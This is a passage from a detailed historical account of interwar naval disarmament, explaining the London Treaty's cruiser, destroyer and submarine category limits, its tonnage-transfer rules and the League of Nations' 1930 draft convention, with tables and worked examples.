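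The reply called the scheme "even more unacceptable" than the British proposal at Geneva. Britain had eventually offered a total tonnage limit at Geneva that covered light cruisers, and the compromise removed it. The United States could also have built unlimited light cruisers, but it had less use for them because it had few bases and fewer liners to arm than Britain. A high limit on heavy cruisers would hardly have restricted the Americans, but they would have had to pay for a large fleet to keep level with Britain.

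Cushendun answered that the compromise differed from what the Americans had rejected because it divided cruisers by gun size rather than weight. The United States could have had any number of 10,000-ton cruisers with the long range it wanted, provided they carried 6-inch guns. This was accurate, but the Geneva talks had broken down over the 8-inch gun, and Lord Grey, a former foreign secretary, told him that this had made an American refusal absolutely certain.

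Opinions differed even on the tone of the American reply. TIME's *Point Blank* admired its "scathing vigor", while Cushendun told the British Cabinet that it was unobjectionable and merely restated the known American position (*Reduction of Armaments*, 1928). He wanted to delay an answer until after the presidential election in November.

Italy replied in early October that it would not discuss navies separately from armies and air forces, and that it still preferred a single total for each navy. It would accept any limit, however low, if no other continental European power exceeded it. It also objected that the common maximum would oblige each country to present and carry out as large a programme as possible. Italy could legally have declared as many heavy cruisers as France, but it would have had to build them to achieve equality in practice.

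Only Japan accepted the compromise in principle. One attraction was probably the common maximum, which would have given Japan formal equality with Britain and the United States in heavy cruisers, although the compromise would also have left British and American light cruisers unlimited.

By 13 November Bridgeman was telling the Commons that the compromise was dead. Stephen Roskill, a historian of the Royal Navy, thought it seemed "entirely reasonable" in retrospect, but Carlton, who quotes him, found that view hard to understand. The compromise might have been reasonable as a way to restart the Commission's work, but after Geneva the British had little excuse for expecting American consent.

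### Gibson accepts the French method

The American reply of September also contained an offer, which attracted less attention than the refusal. The United States would consider letting any power vary the tonnage of its classes by an agreed percentage, provided that any increase in one class was deducted from the others to keep the total fixed. It would take into account the special needs of France and Italy. Cushendun told the Lords that Britain had already considered and rejected this idea, but promised to examine it again.

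Gibson made the offer publicly on 22 April 1929, under the new president, Herbert Hoover, at the Preparatory Commission's new session in Geneva. He said that his government still preferred category limits. According to the Australian Press Association's *America and Naval Limitations*, other countries would not accept them, so the United States was looking for a method that they would, and was "disposed to accept the French proposal as a basis of discussion". In the statement published by the American Presidency Project, Gibson specified that this meant agreement only on the method, not on any tonnage or on the percentages that a navy could transfer.

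Gibson was referring to the French compromise proposal of 1927, which set no limit on transfers among auxiliaries, whereas the Americans wanted an agreed percentage. If a navy had 300,000 tons of auxiliaries, including 50,000 tons of submarines, a transfer of 10% of the receiving category would allow it 55,000 tons of submarines. A transfer of 10% of its total auxiliary tonnage would allow it 80,000. Under the French version, it could use all 300,000 tons for submarines. Gibson had accepted the principle of transfer but left open the percentage, which would determine its practical effect.

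This largely explains why the United States, which had defended category limits, could accept some transfer of tonnage between them. If only a small percentage could be transferred, it would keep nearly everything it valued in those limits, including equality with Britain in each type and a known maximum for every rival. Under the compromise of 1928, it had faced a worse prospect, an agreement that strictly limited some ships but set no limit on others, including British light cruisers. Gibson now said that his government would accept any reduction, however drastic, that left no type of warship unrestricted.

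Transfers might also help with the cruiser dispute, because two navies with equal totals could have different mixes of ships. In the Commons on 24 April (Hansard, 1929), Chamberlain welcomed the "greater elasticity" of the suggestions, which might adjust the agreed strengths of the two navies to their different circumstances. He added that Britain had always wanted to restrict every class and had given way in 1928 only in the hope of making progress.

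Officials in Washington presented the approval of flexible categories as a new departure, according to the Horowhenua Chronicle. But Joseph Kenworthy, a Labour member of Parliament, pointed out to Chamberlain that the Americans had made a similar offer in September 1928. The main difference was that the earlier offer had come at the end of a rejection. The Gisborne Times' *Arms Limitation* (1929) reported that US Representative Britten called Gibson's speech a complete surrender of the American principles of 1927 and "another naval victory for British diplomacy", although the speech approved a method that the French had proposed and the British had refused.

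Gibson also offered to consider a way of comparing ships by more than their tonnage, an idea that became important in the Anglo-American talks before the London conference of 1930. The Commission did not debate his proposal. On 6 May Sato asked for more time to study the American suggestions, Cushendun supported him, and the delegates postponed the naval clauses. Gibson (1929) reported to Washington that René Massigli, the French delegate, had meanwhile withdrawn his country's demand for international supervision. The Commission adjourned the same day, leaving its president to recall it when the principal naval powers were ready.

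## The London Treaty's category limits and transfer rules, 1930

The five Washington powers met in London on 21 January 1930, this time with France and Italy taking full part. Ramsay MacDonald, Britain's Labour prime minister, presided. Henry Stimson, Hoover's secretary of state, led the American delegation, and Prime Minister André Tardieu led the French delegation. On 22 April all five powers signed a treaty, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

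### The French claim

France had set out its position in a memorandum to Britain in December 1929, which the United Press Association's *French View* (1929) summarised in four points. The first two were that naval disarmament was part of a general limitation that the League had to settle, and that land, sea and air forces were interdependent. The third, that French tonnage would depend on French needs, was much the same doctrine of absolute requirements that Beatty had put forward in 1921. The fourth was that the conference would have to consider the guarantees of security each country required. France still preferred a single total tonnage, but was ready to accept a compromise on how a navy divided it among types.

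The French figures followed in mid-February. France had 681,808 tons and wanted 724,479 by 1936 (The Spectator, 1930). The claim included 99,000 tons of submarines and 258,000 tons of light cruisers and destroyers. Tardieu defended it to journalists by pointing out that France had had 1,149,000 tons in service or under construction in 1914, and that it was the only power spending less on its navy than before the war (*Naval Conference*, United Press Association, 1930).

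The increase of 43,000 tons, or about 6%, looks small partly because the French starting figure already included ships that France was still building or had only authorised. Italy's comparable figure was about 361,000 tons. France also intended to use some or all of the 70,000 tons of battleships that it could have begun under the Washington Treaty but had not. It gave as its reason "a new type of battleship", which The Spectator took to mean Germany's "pocket battleship", a small but heavily armed ship.

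### Joining the two methods

On 27 January the heads of the delegations listened for three and a half hours as the French and Italians argued about whose item should come first on the agenda. Stimson complained about the wasted time in a telegram printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Papers relating to the foreign relations of the United States, 1930* (1930). France wanted to begin with the method of limitation, and Italy with the ratios between navies and the size of their totals. They agreed to follow alphabetical order, which put France first. The Italians had some reason to be stubborn, because an agreement on method would not advance their claim to equality with France.

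A committee of all the delegations then considered three methods: global tonnage, categories, and categories with some transfer between them. René Massigli presented a French plan for the third, which the French called "transactional", meaning a compromise. According to the Auckland Sun's *Powers' Navy Needs* (1930), each power would declare a total tonnage and divide it among six categories. It could then move an agreed percentage, perhaps 10%, from one category to another if it gave notice and made an equal cut elsewhere.

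This was a substantial concession, because the French compromise of 1927 had set no limit on transfers among auxiliaries. With a 10% limit, a government would have to keep fairly close to its category figures. If the percentage applied to the receiving category, France with 99,000 tons of submarines could add only 9,900 more, or about six boats of 1,500 tons. The size of the French submarine quota now mattered much more than the right to exceed it.

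The *Manchester Guardian* still objected that transfers would bring "continual unsettlement" of whatever balance the conference arranged. It wanted transfers limited to a low percentage of tonnage and to as few categories as possible. A Royal Navy planner could have made the same complaint in 1927, but by 1930 the British government was proposing transfers.

A.V. Alexander, the minister in charge of the navy, explained the British plan to the committee on 4 February. The Southland Times' *Naval Armaments* (1930) and the New Zealand Herald's *Limitation of Navies* (1930) reported the plan's terms and what the other delegations wanted.

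| Position | Battleships and carriers | Heavy cruisers | Light cruisers and destroyers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Transfer of about 10% | Transfer of about 10% | Transfer of about 10% | Transfer of about 10% |
| Britain | No transfer | Limited transfer to smaller surface ships | Free transfer between the two | No provision for transfer |
| United States | Some carrier tonnage could go to light cruisers | No transfer | Transfer between the two | No transfer |
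| Treaty | No transfer | No transfer, apart from an American option | Transfer of up to 10% | No transfer |

Japan was reported to favour the British formula as long as it left submarines alone. Italy reserved its position until the conference came to actual figures. It also objected that the right to transfer a percentage of tonnage was of no practical use to a small navy. A power with three 10,000-ton cruisers could not transfer 10% of their tonnage, because it could not give up 3,000 tons without scrapping a whole ship.

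The meeting ended close to deadlock, and on 6 February the delegations handed the matter to experts. By early March the experts had agreed on six categories: battleships, carriers, heavy cruisers, light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. For France and Italy, light cruisers and destroyers would count as one category (Evening Post, *Plan of Limitation*, 1930). The committee finished its report on the two methods about a week later (*Slow Progress*, press dispatch, 12 March).

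The single category would have let France divide its 258,000 tons between light cruisers and destroyers as it liked. Unlike the compromise Britain had refused in April 1927, it would not have let France exchange destroyers for the largest cruisers, because heavy cruisers now had their own category. Submarines also had their own limit, so the plan met the two main British objections while leaving France some of the freedom it had wanted since 1926.

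### The limits in Part III

Part III of the treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets the category limits. They applied to completed ships on 31 December 1936, and each navy had to dispose of any excess gradually before then.

| Type | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
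| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Sum of the four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

The sums are for comparison only, because the treaty set no overall total. It limited the United States to eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain to fifteen and Japan to twelve. Cruisers counted as heavy if they had guns larger than 6.1 inches (155 millimetres), and as light otherwise. A destroyer could displace no more than 1,850 tons and carry guns no larger than 5.1 inches. Only 16% of a navy's destroyer tonnage could go into ships of more than 1,500 tons. For Britain and the United States, that meant 24,000 tons, enough for twelve destroyers of the maximum size.

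Separate categories made it easier to reach agreement with Japan, because a single total would have forced the two governments to settle on one percentage. Japan's delegates had come to London demanding 70% of American strength, and Stimson thought the Senate would never ratify a treaty that began by conceding it. The treaty gave Japan 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, exactly 70% in light cruisers, slightly over 70% in destroyers and 100% in submarines, or 69.8% across the four categories together. Japan could therefore say it had nearly obtained its ratio, while the Americans could say they had kept the Washington ratio in the ships they cared about most.

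The equal submarine limit of 52,700 tons was close to what Japan would have had anyway. In February the Americans had suggested 60,000 tons for themselves and 40,000 for Japan. Senator David Reed, who handled much of the bargaining, then calculated that Japan would have 52,000 tons left in 1936 if it scrapped its boats at thirteen years old. Equality therefore required the Americans and British to come down to about that level. Shidehara, the Japanese foreign minister, told the American ambassador that Japan wanted submarines only for coastal defence and did not care about the ratio. The ambassador had earlier reported another explanation, that Japan might use them to weaken an American fleet crossing the Pacific.

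The treaty also staggered the completion of the last three American heavy cruisers. The United States expected to have fifteen by 1935, but could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Japan's 108,400 tons came to 72% of the tonnage of fifteen American ships of 10,000 tons each, and its share would drop to 60% only after the treaty had expired. Reed had worked out this arrangement with Matsudaira, the Japanese ambassador in London. It mostly postponed the disagreement until the next conference, due in 1935.

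### Moving tonnage

Article 17 permitted tonnage transfers only between light cruisers and destroyers, in either direction. A transfer could not exceed 10% of the receiving category's allotment.

| Navy | Most it could add to light cruisers (tons) | Most it could add to destroyers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14,350 | 15,000 |
| British Commonwealth | 19,220 | 15,000 |
| Japan | 10,045 | 10,550 |

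If Britain used the whole allowance for light cruisers, it could have 211,420 tons of them, but its destroyer limit would fall from 150,000 to 130,780 tons. If it chose destroyers instead, it could have 165,000 tons of them and 177,200 of light cruisers. With l for British light-cruiser tonnage and d for destroyer tonnage, the limits were:

- l + d ≤ 342,200
- l ≤ 211,420
- d ≤ 165,000.

The treaty set a mixed cap, much tighter than the one Alexander had proposed in February. Under free transfer, Britain could have used all 342,200 tons for light cruisers, leaving none for destroyers. The Americans could hardly have considered that parity in cruisers. With the 10% limit on transfers, Britain could gain at most three 6,400-ton cruisers by giving up about thirteen 1,500-ton destroyers.

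Even this may overstate the British gain before 1937. Article 20 limited Britain to 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers completed by the end of 1936, apart from those it was already building. Britain would therefore probably have had to use any transferred tonnage to keep old cruisers in service.

The narrow rule also suited Britain on submarines. A navy could not transfer destroyer or cruiser tonnage to submarines, so the sudden change that Cecil had feared in 1927 was impossible among the three powers. But Britain could build up to 15,000 tons of extra escorts by giving up light cruisers. *Naval Tonnage*, an Evening Post report, noted that in December 1930 Britain accepted much freer transfers for small navies in the League's draft convention, though again not for submarines.

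After signing the treaty, the Americans asked their partners to rule out another kind of transfer. The article on replacement let a power replace over-age ships within a "category", which could have been taken to mean cruisers as a whole. In notes exchanged in May and June, Japan and Britain agreed that a navy could replace an old cruiser only with one of the same type, light or heavy. Britain kept an exception for its *Effingham* class, whose 7.5-inch guns made them heavy cruisers, because it meant to replace them with light cruisers carrying 6-inch guns.

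### Eighteen heavy cruisers or fifteen

The United States could build eighteen heavy cruisers. Under Article 18, it could give up any of the last three and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each.

The figure of 15,166 tons comes from the British total of 339,000 tons for both classes of cruiser. Fifteen American heavy cruisers came to 150,000 tons and the American light-cruiser limit was 143,500, which left the United States 45,500 tons short of Britain. Dividing 45,500 by three gives 15,166⅔. If the Americans gave up all three ships, they would have 338,998 tons of cruisers, two tons fewer than Britain.

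| Fleet | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) | All cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States with 18 heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| United States with 15 heavy cruisers | 150,000 | 188,998 | 338,998 |
| British Commonwealth | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |

With fifteen heavy cruisers, the American fleet would have been almost identical to the British one. The remaining difference of 3,200 tons in heavy cruisers arose because two of the British ships displaced only 8,400 tons each.

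The option let the powers define parity without agreeing on the relative value of heavy and light cruisers. Gibson had suggested in 1929 that they compare ships by more than tonnage, but any formula for this was open to dispute. Article 18 in effect let the United States exchange one ton of heavy cruiser for about one and a half tons of light cruiser. Nobody had to show that this rate reflected fighting power, since the United States could still build all eighteen heavy cruisers if it thought the rate too low.

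The American plan of February had also given Britain an option, to build eighteen heavy cruisers if it accepted a lower total. The treaty gave an option only to the United States. Britain had little reason to mind, since it had spent three years trying to persuade other navies to build fewer heavy cruisers.

### What each side gave up in cruisers

The treaty settled the quarrel of 1927 by establishing two classes of cruiser, as Britain had wanted. The United States could have eighteen heavy cruisers, but any other new cruiser it built could carry guns of no more than 6.1 inches, a restriction Gibson had refused at Geneva.

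In return, the Americans got eighteen heavy cruisers, fewer than the twenty-five they had asked for in 1927 but more than the twelve Britain had offered. Britain also dropped its attempt to limit the size of American light cruisers, so the United States could build them at 10,000 tons, with the range it wanted. The Anglo-French compromise of 1928 would have allowed such ships too, but the treaty also capped their total tonnage.

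The two senior American naval advisers disagreed about how many heavy cruisers the United States needed. Admiral Jones, who had insisted on twenty-five at Geneva, still thought that twenty-one were essential, while Admiral Pratt supported eighteen. Senator Joseph Robinson, one of the delegates, argued that twenty-one American ships would lead Japan to demand so many that Australia and New Zealand would start building heavy cruisers of their own. The United States would then have had parity with Britain but not with the British Empire.

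Britain's main concession was in the number of its cruisers. The American plan of February allowed it fifty: fifteen heavy ones, fourteen new light ones totalling 91,000 tons, and twenty-one older light ones totalling 101,200. These add up to the 339,000 tons in the treaty. The treaty did not include the figure of fifty, because it limited light cruisers only by tonnage, but Britain could not have many more without building very small ships.

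In 1927 the Admiralty had said that Britain needed at least seventy cruisers. The treaty immediately reduced the British battle fleet to fifteen ships, which by the Admiralty's old reckoning needed twenty-five cruisers. That left only twenty-five of Britain's fifty cruisers to protect trade. If Jellicoe's assumption about the share refitting or refuelling held, about eighteen of these would have been at sea, or one for every 4,400 miles of trade route, compared with the one for every 2,500 miles that he had argued for.

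Even a fleet of fifty cruisers depended on Britain keeping old, small ships. The fourteen new cruisers would average 6,500 tons, while the older ones averaged 4,800. If Britain eventually replaced them all with 6,500-ton ships, its limit would allow only twenty-nine light cruisers, for a total of forty-four cruisers.

Britain could also have had fifty cruisers under the American offer of July 1927, but it would then have faced twenty-five American heavy cruisers instead of the eighteen allowed by the London Treaty. This supports the British claim at Geneva that the number of cruisers it needed depended partly on what guns other cruisers carried. But Britain's acceptance of fifty within three years counts against its claim that seventy was an absolute requirement.

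### Why France and Italy stayed out

France and Italy signed the treaty's other parts. These postponed new battleships until 1937, with exceptions for tonnage the two countries had not yet built, and limited ordinary submarines to 2,000 tons. Each power also agreed to report every new warship's type, displacement and guns within a month of laying it down. This gave rivals less warning than the year's notice France had offered in 1927, but it applied to actual ships. None of these provisions limited the total tonnage of French or Italian cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

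By mid-March the experts had a scheme of categories with special treatment for France and Italy, but the governments could not agree on the numbers to put in it. The dispute over how to count tonnage is therefore a weak explanation for their failure to agree.

Britain's difficulty with France was the size of the fleet France claimed. France had asked for ten new and two old heavy cruisers, and MacDonald would concede only seven new ones, one more than the Admiralty advised. He had promised the Americans low British figures and could not keep them low if France built a much larger fleet. The French claim also included 99,000 tons of submarines, nearly twice the British limit, which would have been just as much of a threat whether tonnage was limited by a single total or by category.

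France said that it might manage with less tonnage if it had a guarantee of help against attack. Britain refused to give one, though it was willing to sign an agreement to consult in a crisis. Stimson and Dwight Morrow, another American delegate, doubted that consultation alone would bring the French tonnage figures down. The United States would not join any Mediterranean pact. In June 1932, Stimson still wrote in a U.S. Department of State telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Acting Chairman of the American Delegation*, that the French had refused to disarm without further security and the British had refused to provide it.

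Italy would accept almost any level, however low, as long as it was the same as France's. Equality at the French figure would have given Italy the right to 724,479 tons, about twice its existing fleet, while equality at the Italian figure would have required France to give up almost half its navy. France was prepared to consider equality in the Mediterranean but wanted an additional margin for its other coasts and its colonies, and Italy objected to the margin.

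No transfer rule could have settled this, because France and Italy disagreed about whether their limits should be equal at all. Pride also mattered a good deal. According to *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, an article in *Saber and Scroll*, Briand found no seat at the great powers' table in Washington and ended up among the British dominions, while Italy was delighted with its equality in battleships.

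The Italians privately told the Americans that they could make concessions if Britain offered them some security in the Mediterranean, which suggests that their demand for parity was partly a bargaining position. But Britain was no more willing to guarantee Italy's security than France's.

### If an outsider built

Leaving out two major navies created a problem for Britain, which had accepted fixed limits on its cruisers and destroyers while France could build as many submarines as it could afford. By 23 February Stimson was already considering a three-power treaty with a withdrawal clause to protect the British. His government liked the idea because it expected lower limits without France.

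Stimson's early draft would have required a power that felt threatened to call a conference, and to give six months' notice if the conference failed. Dulles had suggested something similar at Geneva in 1927. The clause as adopted, Article 21, allowed a much quicker response. A party that believed new construction by an outside power had materially affected its security could notify the others of the increase it needed in each category, give its reasons, and then make the increase. The other two parties could each make a proportionate increase in the same categories, and all three had to consult.

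Suppose France built many submarines and Britain decided it needed another 30,000 tons of destroyers. This would be 20% of the British limit, so the United States could also add 30,000 tons and Japan 21,100. All three limits would rise even if the French programme had nothing to do with the United States or Japan.

The clause kept the ceiling on destroyers from leaving Britain short of escorts, but it also made the limits less certain, because each power judged its own needs and the others had no veto. The Americans could not agree on what a proportionate increase meant. Charles Francis Adams, the secretary of the navy, thought the United States could respond with heavy cruisers if Britain added light ones, while Pratt and Reed thought it could not.

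### The bargain of 1931

The treaty allowed France and Italy to join Part III later, on terms to be agreed. British officials spent the next year trying to arrange this. Robert Craigie, head of the Foreign Office's American department, travelled between Paris and Rome to discuss building programmes.

Lord Tyrrell, the British ambassador in Paris, explained the French objections to an American colleague, whose account is in U.S. State Department records. Craigie's proposals gave France less than its minimum and would have left it with 100,000 tons of obsolete ships at the end of 1936, against only 8,000 for Italy. France's comfortable lead on paper would therefore have consisted largely of old ships.

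Under any tonnage limit, whether by category or as a single total, an old destroyer counted as much as a new one of the same weight. The Washington powers had mostly avoided this problem with battleships by listing the ships each navy could keep and the years in which it could replace them. With hundreds of smaller ships, the effect of a limit depended on the replacement rules as well as the totals.

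*Agreement on Limitation Basis Believed Near*, a British Official Wireless report, announced that Arthur Henderson, the foreign secretary, and Alexander left for Paris with Craigie on 23 February 1931. Within about a week they had terms that both France and Italy accepted, and TIME described Britain as the "honest broker" between them. But the agreement covered only the principles and some of the details. When the three governments tried to turn it into a treaty that spring, France said that it could begin ships in 1935 and 1936 to replace others that would become over-age after the agreement expired. Italy and Britain thought that this would give France a head start in the next round of building. The bargain collapsed, and France and Italy never joined Part III.

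## The League's draft convention of 1930 and its fate

The Preparatory Commission met again in November 1930, eighteen months after Gibson had told it he would accept the French method as a basis for discussion. Seven governments that had attended the London conference (the United States, Britain, Canada, the Irish Free State, France, Italy and Japan) brought a joint naval text, and the Commission adopted most of it. It approved the whole draft convention on 5 December, over Soviet and German objections. The naval chapter set a single tonnage total for each navy, as France and Italy had wanted since 1926, and a ceiling for each type of ship, as Britain had wanted.

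### Three articles and three tables

The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) set out its tonnage limits in three articles, each tied to a table. Article 11 limited each party's "global tonnage" to its figure in Table I. Under Article 12, each party declared in Table II how it intended to divide that total among categories. Article 13 let it change the division later, on two conditions. No category could rise above a ceiling in Table III, and the party had to notify all the other parties, the League's secretary-general and a new Permanent Disarmament Commission before it laid down any ship that would use the transferred tonnage. Table III would also state how much notice each party had to give.

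The draft convention used a mixed cap, which limited both total tonnage and the tonnage in each category. Table I gave the total T, Table II the category figures cᵢ, and Table III the category ceilings cᵢ + aᵢ.

The Commission had no authority to fix national limits, so Table I consisted of parties called A to G beside an empty column. Most of the numbers elsewhere in the chapter came from the Washington and London treaties, and a note explained that they were only illustrations. For Table III the Commission supplied three principles in place of figures:

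- The ceilings had to take account of each power's special circumstances and of the types of ship involved.
- Navies of up to 100,000 tons could transfer tonnage freely among surface ships.
- For larger navies, the amount of the transfer would vary in inverse ratio to the total tonnage.

The last principle was ambiguous. Suppose a navy of 600,000 tons could transfer 10,000 tons. Read literally, the principle would let a navy of 150,000 tons transfer four times as much, or 40,000 tons. But if the drafters meant that the percentage should vary inversely with total tonnage, both navies could transfer 10,000 tons, which is 1.7% of the larger fleet and 6.7% of the smaller.

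Small navies had good reason to want more freedom, since a percentage of their tonnage might not amount to a single ship, as Italy had argued in London. According to the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932), which reprints the Commission's report, the Swedish delegate regarded the three principles as compensation to small navies for accepting many rules that the great powers had written for themselves.

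The delegates disagreed about the principles almost as soon as they had adopted them. Cecil, again representing Britain, said that the principle on special circumstances governed the other two, which would have allowed the conference to restrict even a small navy. Sweden, supported by five other states, rejected any reading that weakened the guarantees. Gibson's American delegation assumed that the inverse ratio would not apply to powers that had signed the Washington and London treaties. The five largest naval powers had signed both, so on that reading the ratio would have restricted only the few other navies above 100,000 tons.

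Britain also obtained the restriction to surface ships. Hall explains that it prevented a small power from turning its entire fleet into submarines.

### Moving 10,000 tons

Suppose a navy has a total of 600,000 tons, and the conference has given it ceilings slightly above its declared figures for light cruisers and destroyers but for no other category. The navy must give six months' notice of a transfer.

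| Category | Declared in Table II (tons) | Ceiling in Table III (tons) | After the transfer (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Heavy cruisers | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Light cruisers | 150,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Destroyers | 80,000 | 90,000 | 70,000 |
| Submarines | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | | 600,000 |

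The government follows the rules by giving notice that it will move 10,000 tons from destroyers to light cruisers, waiting six months and then laying down two 5,000-ton cruisers. Other changes to the original fleet would have had different results.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 15,000 tons from destroyers to light cruisers | Forbidden, because light cruisers would reach 165,000 tons |
| 10,000 tons of extra light cruisers with no cut elsewhere | Forbidden, because the total would reach 610,000 tons |
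| 5,000 tons from light cruisers to submarines | Forbidden, because submarines are already at their ceiling |
| 10,000 tons from destroyers to light cruisers, then 5,000 from capital ships to light cruisers | The second transfer is forbidden, because the first used up the whole allowance |
| 10,000 tons from destroyers to light cruisers, with the new ships laid down after one month | Forbidden, because the notice has not run out |
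| 10,000 tons from capital ships to light cruisers | Allowed after notice |

Article 13 allowed the last change because it limited increases in a category's tonnage but not reductions. A rival could therefore be sure of each category's maximum but not its minimum.

As with any mixed cap, high ceilings would have made the scheme close to the French method, and low ceilings would have made it close to the British one. Both governments could therefore accept the same text while expecting very different ceilings, which probably helps explain why the Commission agreed on it so easily after four years of deadlock.

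The new freedom was mostly theoretical for Britain, the United States and Japan. Article 13 applied only where a party had not accepted stricter conditions in another treaty, and all three had accepted the London Treaty's 10% limit on transfers between light cruisers and destroyers.

### French and British parts

The total, the declared division and the right to revise that division after notice all came from the French compromise of 1927. The binding ceilings answered the main British objection to that compromise. Britain also gained from the six London categories, which separated heavy cruisers from destroyers, unlike the French groups of 1927. Countries outside the London limits on auxiliaries could still combine light cruisers with destroyers. The lenient treatment of small navies resembled the Swedish suggestion of 1927.

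Britain and France exchanged positions on crews. France wanted separate limits for officers and men in all three services, and Cecil opposed separate limits for navies. Hall records that the United States, Japan and Italy supported Cecil. The delegates compromised on a single total for each navy's personnel, with published figures for officers and men.

Britain also proposed Article 24, which would have set an overall limit on each navy's annual spending on building and maintaining naval equipment, alongside the limits on tonnage. France and Japan objected that direct limits on ships were enough, and Britain and Italy made their acceptance depend on what other naval powers did.

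### Exempt ships and size limits

The draft exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons from the total. It also exempted those of up to 2,000 tons if they had no torpedoes, could not exceed 20 knots, and carried no gun above 6.1 inches and no more than four above 3 inches. Transports and other support ships were exempt under a similar but longer list of conditions. The draft left a separate list of "special vessels" for the conference to complete.

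Submarines were not exempt, so even the small ones that the Anglo-French compromise of 1928 would have left unlimited counted towards the total. The Soviet delegation opposed any exempt class. Its objection failed, but the final text allowed special agreements to limit exempt ships.

The draft also kept the Washington and London size limits of 35,000 tons for each capital ship, 27,000 for each carrier and 2,000 for each submarine. It defined any surface warship over 10,000 tons, other than a carrier, as a capital ship, so a navy could not use its cruiser tonnage to build a 12,000-ton cruiser. The Soviet Union wanted to cut the limits for capital ships to 10,000 tons and 12-inch guns, and several other delegations wanted smaller capital ships or none.

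### Italy's reservation

Italy reserved its position on the whole chapter. It would not finally accept any method until all the powers had agreed on the proportions between their navies and on the maximum tonnages, the same order of business it had argued for in London. The Commission had spent four years trying to settle the method first, so Italy was in effect withholding its consent from the only thing the Commission had settled.

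The reservation was reasonable from Italy's point of view, because a scheme with declared figures and adjustable ceilings could give Italy either equality with France or permanent inferiority, depending on the numbers. But France would not discuss equality, so Italy might wait indefinitely for agreed numbers.

Italy also wanted to replace Articles 11 and 12 with a single article and to drop Table I, leaving only the table of categories. Taken literally, this would have made the category figures the limits. The request was odd because Italy had told Britain two years earlier that it preferred a single total. Italy may simply have thought one table was enough.

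Italy's position on submarines had changed more clearly. In 1926 it had voted with France for a method that favoured submarine building. Now the Italian delegate would let small navies move any amount of tonnage from submarines to destroyers and small cruisers, but opposed transfers the other way. By 1930 France was claiming 99,000 tons of submarines, which may have made Italy more sympathetic to the British view. Spain protested that the Commission had adopted the principles as a compromise, with no reservation except Britain's.

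Yugoslavia argued that an old naval power's total would represent the fleet it needed, while a new state's would represent only the first stage of a fleet it could not yet afford. It wanted the right to list separately how much of its programme it would complete while the convention lasted, and Finland agreed. Five delegations, including Yugoslavia's, insisted that their figures should not bind them after the convention expired, even as a precedent.

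Gibson told the Commission's last meeting that if the conference accepted the draft unchanged, the most anyone could hope for was to stabilise armaments at their existing level.

### From totals to types of ship

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932, with sixty countries represented and Henderson presiding. Few governments said much about the global tonnage scheme. The League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932), compiled in March, lists proposals on Articles 11 to 13 from only three governments. The Soviet Union wanted proportional cuts in tonnage, with less freedom of transfer for the fleets that made the largest cuts. Turkey wanted equal forces for all countries within ten years. Germany proposed changes to the categories.

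The governments also made many other proposals about types of ship. Britain, the United States, Germany, Austria and China wanted to abolish submarines, while Italy would agree only if capital ships were abolished too. Germany also wanted to ban warships above 10,000 tons. The Treaty of Versailles already denied it submarines and larger capital ships, so both proposals would have applied its restrictions to other countries. France would have let a country keep large capital ships and submarines only if it promised to put them at the League's disposal.

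In April the conference asked its technical commissions to identify the most "specifically offensive" weapons. In the naval commission, each country tended to argue that its own ships were defensive. Delegates had made the same arguments about submarines at Washington ten years earlier, and the commission did not resolve them.

The Americans wanted to bring France and Italy into the London Treaty first and then reduce all the treaty limits in proportion. On 22 June Hoover proposed specific cuts of a third in capital ships and submarines and a quarter in carriers, cruisers and destroyers. No navy would keep more than 35,000 tons of submarines. France and Italy would take the same proportional cuts, with the failed bargain of March 1931 as their baseline.

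Hoover's plan would have cut Britain's cruiser tonnage from 339,000 to about 254,000. At the average cruiser size implied by the London Treaty, this meant thirty-seven ships instead of fifty, when the Admiralty had demanded seventy in 1927. The Admiralty again appealed to absolute requirements. On 7 July the British government replied with a plan for smaller ships and guns, limiting capital ships to 11-inch guns and cruisers to 6.1-inch guns. The reply's opening paragraphs warmly welcomed Hoover's proposals, but Commander Kinkaid, an American naval adviser, remarked that the rest could have stood unchanged if those paragraphs had expressed complete disagreement.

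Most of the smaller states accepted Hoover's plan, but France and Japan did not state a position. On 23 July the conference asked the parties to the Washington and London treaties to confer on further naval reductions and report back. Hall thinks the conference "virtually washed its hands of naval matters". The League's scheme for all navies now depended on the five powers whose disagreements had held it up since 1926.

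### The five powers confer

Craigie and Dulles talked privately in London that autumn and made some progress on capital ships. Dulles was willing to consider a maximum of 28,000 tons per ship and 390,000 tons per fleet. Britain could then build fifteen ships of the 26,000 tons it preferred, while the Americans could build thirteen of the maximum size, with 26,000 tons to spare. The proposal applied the idea of a global cap within one category, and it suited both navies because each could choose the size of its ships.

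Britain wanted more cruiser and destroyer tonnage after 1936, partly because of what France might build. The British and Americans therefore put off setting their own figures until France and Italy had settled theirs.

Italy offered to match its annual building to France's until 1936. France refused because, although the existing gap would have remained for those years, continued equal building would eventually have produced equal fleets. France proposed that both countries stop building after their 1931 and 1932 programmes. Italy had not yet announced its 1932 programme, and the British and Americans suspected that the French wanted to prevent Italy from responding to their new battleship, the *Dunkerque*. Craigie and Norman Davis, an American delegate, had a compromise ready on 12 December. The French government fell the next day, and the conference adjourned for Christmas before anyone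 had seriously considered the compromise.

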